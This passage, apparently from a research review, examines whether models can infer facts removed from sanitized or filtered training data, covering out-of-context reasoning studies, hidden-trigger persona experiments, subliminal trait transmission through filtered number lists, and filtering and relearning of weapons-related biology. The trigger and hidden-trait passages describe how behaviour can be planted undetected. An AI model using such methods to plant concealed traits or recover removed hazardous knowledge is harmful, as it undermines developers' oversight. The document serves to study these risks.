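In all these tests, the model read the text while answering. Xin and colleagues say they tested the released dataset, not a model trained on it. Like the predictions of patients' boroughs from clinical notes, the results show that clues survive in sanitized text, but not that a model trained on that text would have learned a particular person's traits.

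Suppose a developer trains a model on the Belfast comment without the writer's name. The model may get slightly better at predicting "fifteens" after "the morra", a general pattern in Northern Irish writing. If Ruth Calloway wrote the comment and someone later asks the model where she lives, nothing it learned from the comment connects her to Belfast.

If every comment kept its username, the model would have something to connect the clues to. But it would still have to link that username to clues spread over many separate comments, and then use those clues when none of the comments was in the prompt. The models in the Reddit tests had a much easier task because they saw each user's comments together.

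None of these studies compared a model's answers about people whose sanitized comments were in its training data with its answers about other people. The danger they demonstrate is that someone could obtain the sanitized text and give it to a model, or that an AI system could search the text and copy passages into its own prompt.

### The cost of removing more

A sanitizer can remove more clues by deleting more text, but that makes the text less useful. In the medical exam test, the patient description raised the model's score from 44 to 69 percent. Azure's tool kept 23 of those 25 percentage points, and rewriting kept 18. With differential privacy, the model scored lower with the new descriptions than with none. One described a patient as in good general health with no abnormalities on examination, then reported tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

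The loss depends on whether the task needs the details that the sanitizer removed. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) masked names, places, organizations, dates, times and other details in standard tests. They then repeated the most affected tests with fewer types of detail masked. The table shows some results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

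| Task | Original | Everything masked | Fewer types masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 96% | 96% | |
| Answering questions that require working with facts in a passage | 92% | 54% | 79% |
| School math problems | 97% | 45% | 90% |
| Working out dates | 93% | 41% | 86% |
| Tracking which of five people holds an object | 100% | 9% | 95% |

Some of these losses are unavoidable, because nobody can work out a date from a question whose dates are missing. Others come from the choice of placeholder. If a program replaces Alice, Bob and Claire with the same tag, a reader can't tell who gave what to whom, which numbered tags would prevent.

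Pal and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained smaller models on masked text. BART, a 2019 model, judged film reviews equally well whether it was trained and tested on original or masked text. But on a test of finding answers in a passage, its score fell from 75 with the original text to 58 with the masked text.

In clinical notes, sanitizers also remove medical facts by mistake. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, ran several tools on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and 204 referral letters to arthritis specialists. For three tools on each set, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 items that the tool had wrongly removed and judged whether each removal changed something clinically relevant, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a test result.

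On the discharge summaries, 444 of the 500 mistakes by a program called Deidentify were clinically relevant, and physicians rated 387 as serious. The figures were 263 and 218 for ClinicalBERT, and 252 and 195 for Llama 3.3. Deidentify wrongly removed about 31,000 tokens from the 2,000 summaries. If the sample is typical, about 14 of the tokens it wrongly removed per summary were clinically relevant, compared with about four for ClinicalBERT.

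The tools did less damage to the referral letters, where between 14 and 89 of the 500 mistakes were clinically relevant. By the researchers' automatic measure, about 95 percent of the letters' content kept its clinical meaning. But a plain mask looks the same whether it replaced a surname or a drug name.

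## Combining hints scattered across training documents

A model that saw sanitized text only during training can't reread it to answer a question. If no single document gives the answer, the model has to combine hints from many of them, which is a form of out-of-context reasoning. Experiments show that models can do this when they train on thousands of consistent hints about something they already know well. The experiments give much less reason to expect it to work with a few hints about a private person.

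### Finding a city from its distances

Suppose a sanitizer replaces every mention of Paris with "City 50337" but keeps the distances to other cities. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts City 50337 somewhere on a ring around Sydney. The distance from Santiago adds a second ring, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is Paris, even though no sentence names it.

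In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a city's identity from such sentences alone. They gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training example asked for the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city, and gave the answer. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't associate a code with neighboring towns. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so the model couldn't match it to an exact figure it had memorized.

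Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, using new code names each time, on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each coded city. The examples covered 500 known cities per code, with each question in five wordings, plus a few comparisons between the coded cities. They then asked the model about the coded cities' real names, countries and food, with none of the distances in the prompt.

On average, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. They also had to pick a local dish from five options, and the four wrong ones came from nearby countries. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for a random guess, although no training example mentioned food.

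A model might often name Paris simply because Paris is famous. Treutlein and colleagues therefore based the naming test's baseline on how often the models gave each city's name in answer to questions about any of the five codes. A model that always answered "Paris" would score 20 percent, the same as its baseline. For the multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat these baselines.

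The researchers chose famous cities because the method worked poorly for others. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model's existing bias toward better-known cities outweighed the evidence for the correct one. A model would have similar trouble identifying a patient's small hometown.

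Every training example and test question also included an instruction explaining that each code stood for a real city. A sanitized corpus might not provide this help.

### Coins, functions and parity

Treutlein and colleagues designed four other tasks in which the answer appears only when a model combines many examples.

| Hidden fact | What one example shows | Examples bearing on it | Result for GPT-3.5 |
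|---|---|---|---|
| A city's identity | One distance or direction | 5,045 | Named the city 56% of the time |
| How biased a coin is | One flip | 1,500 | Usually a weak trace of the right answer |
| A mathematical function | One input and its output | About 5,000 | Could define most of the simple functions |
| Which two functions are in use | Three inputs and outputs from one of them | 6,000 | Poor, but above the baseline |
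| Whether a variable is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of variables is odd or even | Up to 32,000 | Gave the right value 80% probability |

In the coin task, Treutlein and colleagues trained some models on flips of a coin that landed on one side 70 percent of the time, and others on flips of a coin that did so 80 percent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples could give the answer. When asked which bias the coin had, every model leaned toward 80 percent, but the models trained on the 80 percent coin leaned further. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by training coin.

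A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have learned something about a hidden fact. Someone who can read its probabilities and compare them with those of similar models may find information missing from its answers.

The parity task is the clearest case of documents that are harmless separately. If one example shows that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, X1 is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so a sanitizer that checked only that example would find no information about X1. But if another example shows that X2 + X3 is even, X1 must be 1. GPT-3.5 gave the right values a probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

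Results with functions were inconsistent. Each of 19 functions had a random six-letter name, and the training examples showed only inputs and outputs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. GPT-3.5 could often write the definition of x − 1, but it failed on x + 5, tending to answer x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate test, it learned x + 883, which it had probably not seen often before.

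Treutlein and colleagues also removed the function names to test whether a model needs a label to attach what it learns to. They trained each model on examples from two functions, chosen from a list of five, without indicating which function had produced each example. The models picked the right pair more often than the baseline but still did badly. This result suggests that a stable label helps, although the task differed from the others in more than the missing names.

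### Combining the hints during training

A fine-tuned model might store the examples and solve the puzzle only when someone asks about it. To check this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that hadn't been fine-tuned on them. Without writing out any reasoning, it did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. GPT-4o did better on the cities, but still worse than fine-tuning. A model that can't solve the puzzle with the examples in its prompt probably can't solve it by recalling them either, so the researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models worked out the hidden facts during training.

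The comparison doesn't show that training a model on the hints is more dangerous than publishing them, because the prompt held far fewer examples than the training set and the model had to answer immediately. If the distances were published, a person with a map could find Paris from a few of them.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On the cities task, its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, it was no better at predicting new examples like those in training, but it answered more questions about the hidden facts correctly, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the training task better. It may not come only from size either, since OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned the two models differently.

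Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex reasoning a serious case would require. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### What changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer a simple explanation for how a model trained to predict distances can then answer questions about food. They repeated the city and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, and examined what fine-tuning had changed. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

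Inside a model, a list of numbers h represents each token, and each layer of the model changes those numbers. Wang and colleagues trained an add-on for a single layer and found that it changed h in almost the same direction whatever the text was about. Its effect was close to

h → h + v

where v is a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. To test this, they removed the add-on and added only v. The model still showed some of the same generalization. They also trained a steering vector directly, adding it only at the code name in the city and function tasks, and it did at least as well as LoRA.

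Their explanation is that the model's representation of Tokyo, for example, already connects it to Japan, its food and its location. Fine-tuning makes the code name activate that representation because doing so helps predict distances. The answers about food then come from what the model already knew. In another of their tasks, a model learned to choose safe options over risky ones, and the direction of v matched words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages.

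If this is right, recovery depends mostly on whether the model already has a concept of the answer. Training could connect a patient's code name to Tokyo, but it would have much more trouble connecting the code name to Ruth Calloway if the model had never encountered her, because the model would have no representation of her to activate.

The account doesn't cover every case. When Wang and colleagues trained add-ons for all the layers, Gemma barely generalized on the city and function tasks. Repeated training on the same function also produced quite different vectors, so no single direction means "divide by four". In a task where the model had to report that a hidden trigger changed its behavior, neither LoRA nor steering vectors worked.

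### Recognizing a chatbot from its description

In other experiments, researchers train a model on openly stated facts and test whether it can apply them in a different setting. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it to reply as each chatbot, without giving it any examples of that chatbot's replies.

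The model gave almost no correct replies when the same description was repeated during training, but it succeeded when the researchers wrote each description in 300 different ways. Even when only 10 percent of the training examples were paraphrases, it scored above the 2 percent of an untrained model. It also had some success when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required it to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. Larger models did better.

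Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the task. They trained models on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. The test prompt contained replies typical of one chatbot, followed by a question asking the model for its name. This resembles re-identification, in which a model reads about a person in one document and later has to recognize that person's unsigned writing.

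GPT-4o gave the name Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time after seeing replies in German, compared with 49 percent without seeing any replies. It failed to recognize Albatross, which answers every question with the wrong choice of yes or no, or Axolotl, which favors words that begin with a vowel. Seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, recognized none of the three.

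Imran and colleagues then moved the replies into training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds, each with 50 replies containing more words that began with vowels. A model already trained on the chatbot descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while one that hadn't been trained on them needed all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often at first, which suggests that it had linked vowel-heavy replies to Axolotl's description. It used the name less often after the second round and had fallen below its starting rate by the sixth, perhaps because it was forgetting the descriptions.

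### Connecting two facts without writing down the steps

Two documents would be enough to connect Ruth Calloway to Port Ansel, one linking her to the Skerry Light and the other linking the lighthouse to the town. A model can name the town immediately only if it recalls the lighthouse and then the town without writing anything in between.

The best models can sometimes combine well-known facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (he was 86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent.

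In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could combine two facts from memory, after checking that they could recall each fact separately. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, succeeded 37 to 64 percent of the time. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the models were right every time.

Those facts concerned popular subjects that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Models do worse with newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This suggests that a model would be more likely to work out Ruth's town if the Skerry Light were famous than if one document mentioned it once.

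Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in training text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The models correctly answered up to 76 percent of the two-step questions about these people that had not been used in fine-tuning. For everyone else, they answered only 1 or 2 percent of two-step questions, despite recalling up to 97 percent of the single facts. The models seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people, but not a method that worked for everyone.

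Those models had at most 774 million weights, but larger models struggle too. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only models with 8 billion weights reached about 50 percent on a simple two-step question about a birth year, although every model scored at least 99 percent on the one-step version. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a standard model answered almost no two-step questions when the linking person or thing had never appeared in a two-step example. A redesigned model answered nearly all of them if it trained only on the answers, but when it trained on every word, as language models normally do, its accuracy rose and then fell. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can acquire the skill, but only with a lot of training data.

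How a document states a fact also affects whether a model can use it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, their capitals and an animal for which each capital was famous. They trained one copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on plain statements, each worded ten ways, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. They trained another copy on passages that made the connection indirectly. For example, a passage might state that Copperton is colored green and two other cities are colored red and blue, then add that Andoria's capital is colored green.

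| Test | Plain statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58% | 99% |
| Question in reverse | 53% | 98% |
| Two-step question | 39% | 93% |

After training on the plain statements, the model gave "Copperton" about the same probability following "the capital of Andoria is" as following "the capital of Andoria is not". It had learned that the words go together, which was enough to answer a direct question but little else. A model that only sees a patient's name near a town's name may therefore learn less than it appears to.

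But the same result suggests that if a program deletes the plain statement of a fact and misses an indirect one, the remaining text could teach the fact in a more usable form. However, each indirect passage contained the whole fact, so a careful enough sanitizer could have found it without comparing documents.

Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes down which lighthouse Ruth keeps, and then where that lighthouse stands, both facts are in its context. The models Detkov and colleagues tested reliably combined facts that were in their context. A person can get the same effect by asking for each fact in turn. Failures on two-step questions therefore offer little protection once a model can recall each fact separately.

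### Personas inferred from harmless details

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model could take on the persona of someone its training data never named. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and describe it in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. Betley and colleagues trained the model on answers that were each harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, then asked for its name, its parents' names, its birthplace and its doctor's name. They also trained a version on mostly ordinary answers, with the biographical details appearing only alongside a trigger, to see whether the persona would stay hidden until the trigger appeared.

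Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and asked it each of 175 questions 20 times. When they asked who it was, it often gave answers such as "the chancellor of Germany." But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" The version with a trigger made the same mistake when the trigger was present. Training seems to have made Hitler a likely answer in general, without producing a consistent character.

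That matters for research on whether models can adopt harmful goals, but less for sanitization. The model still connected scattered details to the person they described, which it could do because its earlier training data included a lot about Hitler. The same number of details about Ruth Calloway would describe someone the model had never read about.

Models can also pick up a broader pattern from narrow data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), models trained on political stances within a narrow field endorsed extreme views, such as racist pseudoscience about intelligence, on subjects missing from the data. The effect appeared in several model families and persisted with generic training data added.

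*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested much weaker hints. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 on 99 examples of liking sports teams from the American South and another on 98 examples of liking teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. On nine political questions, both copies answered differently from the original model but similarly to each other. Without the second copy as a control, the change in the first could have looked like evidence that it had inferred the politics of the South.

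A hidden pattern can affect more than one model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes datasets built to cause an unexpected change in a small Qwen model, such as behaving as if it were the nineteenth century. Of these datasets, 72 percent had the same effect on all five other models tested. The rate was 53 percent among those whose effects automated reviewers never guessed correctly. These figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary text has such effects, because the researchers had searched for datasets that did.

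A model's behavior can also change without the model learning new facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character could produce fluent performances with little change in what the model internally treated as true.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pick up a trait from data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

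1. An instruction tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter rejects any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

As a control, another student trains on lists from a model that had no instruction about animals. This lets the researchers tell whether a change came from the teacher's preference or just from training on numbers.

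The effect was sometimes large. After training on lists of numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5 student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. A classifier could hardly distinguish the lists of a teacher that favored pandas from the control lists (AUC 0.53), so a filter for suspicious numbers would have found almost nothing to remove.

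The effect depended on the model, the trait and the task. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on lists from teachers with a preference for those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Single-digit numbers strengthened the effect, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected them to carry less information than three-digit ones.

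Ordinary prose can also pass on a teacher's preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a check confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral one. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 points for elephants, and too small to be clear for owls.

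A sanitizer that rewrites documents with a language model could pass on that model's preferences in the same way. These would be traits of the rewriting model, not secrets of the people in the documents. The risk to those people would be greater if a hospital fine-tuned a model on its original notes and then used that model to write synthetic notes.

Even then, the experiments don't show that a student would learn a particular patient's town. They tested broad preferences, and the teacher had the instruction in its prompt for every list it wrote. A fact about one patient would probably affect very little of what a teacher wrote about anyone else. The students also started from the same model as their teachers, so the results may not apply to a developer who trains an unrelated model on the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which van der Weijden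 and colleagues also used. If that is right, the effect may be weaker or absent when a developer trains all of a model's weights.

### How many hints a private fact leaves

In the city experiment, one in five training examples concerned each hidden city. Lehman and colleagues trained BERT on about 1.2 million notes. If a patient has 20 notes in a collection of that size, only one note in 60,000 concerns that patient, and most of those 20 may contain no clue to the patient's town. Treutlein and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number of examples needed. It may be far lower than 5,045, but their experiment gives no evidence that 20 would be enough.

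Real documents are also more varied. Treutlein and colleagues expect irrelevant text to make the task harder, but they note that variety could help. Berglund and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact were essential. A private fact that appears in only one sentence is neither repeated nor reworded.

The choice of placeholder could matter more than the number of hints. If a sanitizer replaces every town with [TOWN], hints about thousands of towns share one label, and the model cannot tell which hints belong to the same town. If it replaces Port Ansel with "Westry" in every document, a model can combine all the hints about Westry, as GPT-3.5 did for City 50337.

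The person most at risk may be a doctor who appears under the same false name in 5,000 notes, about as many examples as each hidden city had. If the model had also read the doctor's public profile, it might connect the false name to the real one through the clinic, specialty and working hours. The Ankara result suggests that it could just as easily pick a better-known doctor in the same field. A patient with a few notes and no public profile is much safer from this kind of inference.

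Treutlein and colleagues were more concerned about dangerous subjects than about patients. Even after a developer deletes every direct account of a dangerous subject, descriptions of standard laboratory methods may still contain evidence about it. These descriptions far outnumber the notes about any one patient.

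## Removing a whole subject from pretraining data

A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by filtering documents about it out of the pretraining data, the general text the model first trains on. Studies since 2025 show that filtering lowers a model's score on that subject, in some tests to the level of guessing, with little loss on other subjects.

If a filtered model still answers a question about the subject, it may have learned the answer from a document the filter missed. Someone may also have taught it the subject again, through further training or material in the prompt. Or the model may have worked out the answer from related subjects that stayed in the data, as a biology student can work out some medicine. Working out the answer this way is the hardest to prevent, because it would be possible even if the filter missed nothing.

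### Filtering documents about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' knowledge of the removed subject with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions concern biology related to weapons but are meant to be harmless in themselves.

The filter had two stages:

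1. A program searched every document for technical terms that a language model had picked out of scientific papers on the subject. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

A stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main part of training and 9.4 percent in a final phase with more specialized text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5 percent of the documents there. Even running both the word search and the classifier on all the data added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

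Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 percent for guessing randomly among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presented each answer to the model separately and counted the one it assigned the highest probability as its choice.

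| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown together | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Threat-related biology, answers scored separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The model trained with the stronger filter did no better than chance when the answers were scored separately. It still scored 10 points above chance when the options appeared together, compared with 18 points for the unfiltered model, possibly because a model that knows ordinary biology can rule out some wrong options without knowing the right answer.

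A failed experiment in the same study supports that explanation. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents containing false information about the subject, expecting scores to fall further, but they often rose. False documents should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect the added text made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the questions. Scoring a few points above chance on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the subject.

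O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work as well for general tendencies that require no specialized knowledge, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. To remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they used a small language model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, to score each document for harmfulness, then dropped every document above a chosen score. They trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same amount of unfiltered data, and describe the models only as medium-sized.

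Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would yield 25 percent, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a one-third reduction in accuracy above chance, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology, the retained subjects closest to the removed one. Results in mathematics varied with the cutoff score but showed no consistent loss.

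Two-thirds of the model's lead over chance therefore remained after filtering. That remaining lead could have come from documents the filter missed, clues in the questions, or the chemistry and biology left in the data, and the experiment can't distinguish between these sources. The unfiltered model had also learned so little about the subject that a filter could not remove much.

The study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model on its output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on a set of test documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Language models had written the test documents, and real web pages may differ from them in ways that mislead the classifier.

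### Filtering individual words

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents will leave some of the subject behind, because harmless documents can contain a sentence or two about it. In an early example, GPT-2 learned basic French from short French phrases in some of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they removed medicine and tried to keep biology. Their classifier read the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried two treatments:

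- With masking, the model could read the medical words but never had to predict them. Boutet and colleagues had treated words unique to one patient in a similar way.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaced the medical words, so the model never saw them.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. When they wrote free-form answers to common health questions, a model acting as judge rated the answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

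Rathi and Radford also compared how well the models predicted medical text. After token removal, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods slowed medical learning more in larger models than in smaller ones.

Filtering worked even though the classifier mislabeled about 11 percent of tokens, measured against labels that were themselves imperfect. But when Rathi and Radford added random errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Removing more borderline tokens could make up for a poor classifier, though the model then performed somewhat worse on other text.

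The filtered models could still recognize the subject they hadn't learned. Their internal representations separated medical words from other words almost as well as the unfiltered model's, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were mainly distinguishing words they had trained on from words they had not. This distinction was enough to train the models to decline medical questions.

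### Teaching the subject again

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models were reading the answer from the prompt, not recovering what filtering had removed. But a filtered model with a search engine may still be able to answer most of the questions its developer wanted to keep it from answering.

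Further training recovers the removed knowledge more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the subject normally and then had it suppressed. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the text used in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could train on more.

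Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to match the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much as one whose medical knowledge was suppressed after training. Document filtering raised the requirement by only half. With every method, larger models needed less medical text in proportion to their original training. Chen and colleagues left both further training and prompting to later work.

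Slow relearning suggests that a filtered model lacks the subject, since a model with suppressed knowledge may recover it with little training. But a model that has read hundreds of millions of tokens about a subject has been taught it, so its score afterward doesn't show whether it could have worked the subject out on its own.

### Did any model rebuild the subject?

None of the three studies directly measured whether models could rebuild the removed subject. The closest evidence is the models' scores before they were given the missing material. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the models were trained on plenty of biology but scored around chance on medical exams. If they rebuilt any medicine from the biology, it was too little for the exams to detect.

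This is weak evidence for two reasons. Medical exams cover drug names, side effects and trial results, few of which follow from general biology. The models were also very small by current standards. Rathi and Radford could use these exams only for their largest models, because the smaller ones scored too poorly, even without filtering, for a difference to show. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn the subject from a few examples the filter missed, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion weights.

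A direct test could train one model on all the documents, a second on everything except medicine, and a third on everything except medicine and biology. If the second model answered more medical questions correctly than the third, the difference would show how much biology helped. The tester would also have to sort the questions in advance into those whose answers follow from the retained biology and those whose answers depend on a measurement reported only in the removed documents. If keeping biology improved answers only to the first kind, the model would probably be deducing the removed medicine from biology. If it improved answers to both kinds equally, the likelier explanation would be that the filter missed some medical documents or that the model had become better at guessing.

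### Models trained on text from before a certain year

Training a model only on old text is another way to remove a subject. A corpus that ends in 1930 should contain nothing about later discoveries, so a tester doesn't need a classifier to decide which documents are about penicillin treatment or computers.

Researchers have built many models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of Polish text from before 1918, lists several. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, was trained on English text from before 1913. ChronoGPT, built for testing financial forecasts, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

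In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described what they believed was the largest model of this kind. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931. They measured how well it predicted short descriptions of almost 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times*. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

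Even a cutoff date lets in some later text, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their own examples show this is true only if the dates are right and nobody has added to the text.

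Other projects have had similar trouble. According to its description, the 3.29-billion-weight model *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* started from a specially filtered model because the standard one had trained on some later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. Questions about events before the cutoff test the model's knowledge of history, and correct answers about later events suggest that modern text got into the corpus.

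These tests show that later events are harder for models to predict, as expected, since nobody could have deduced the events of the 1950s from the newspapers of 1930. The tests don't measure whether a model could deduce what follows from things people already knew. Levine and colleagues propose testing this by checking whether a model can arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for either test.

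Researchers tested whether models trained on old text could write simple programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few finished programs as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

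The decoder is a small but real deduction, although the model learned the rules of Python from the prompt. The poor results on harder problems are weak evidence that old text is not enough, because these models also had worse training data. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on text scanned with ordinary software gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. A model that fails to reproduce a discovery made after 1930 may therefore be held back by poorly scanned text as much as by missing knowledge.

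### Deducing a deleted fact from facts that were kept

A cleaner test of deduction starts with a single fact and asks whether the remaining facts imply it. Researchers study this mainly in unlearning, which means removing a fact from a model that has already trained on it. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Joan is Ruth's mother but keeps these four:

1. Tom is Ruth's brother.
2. Joan is Tom's mother.
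3. Peter is Ruth's father.
4. Joan is Peter's wife.

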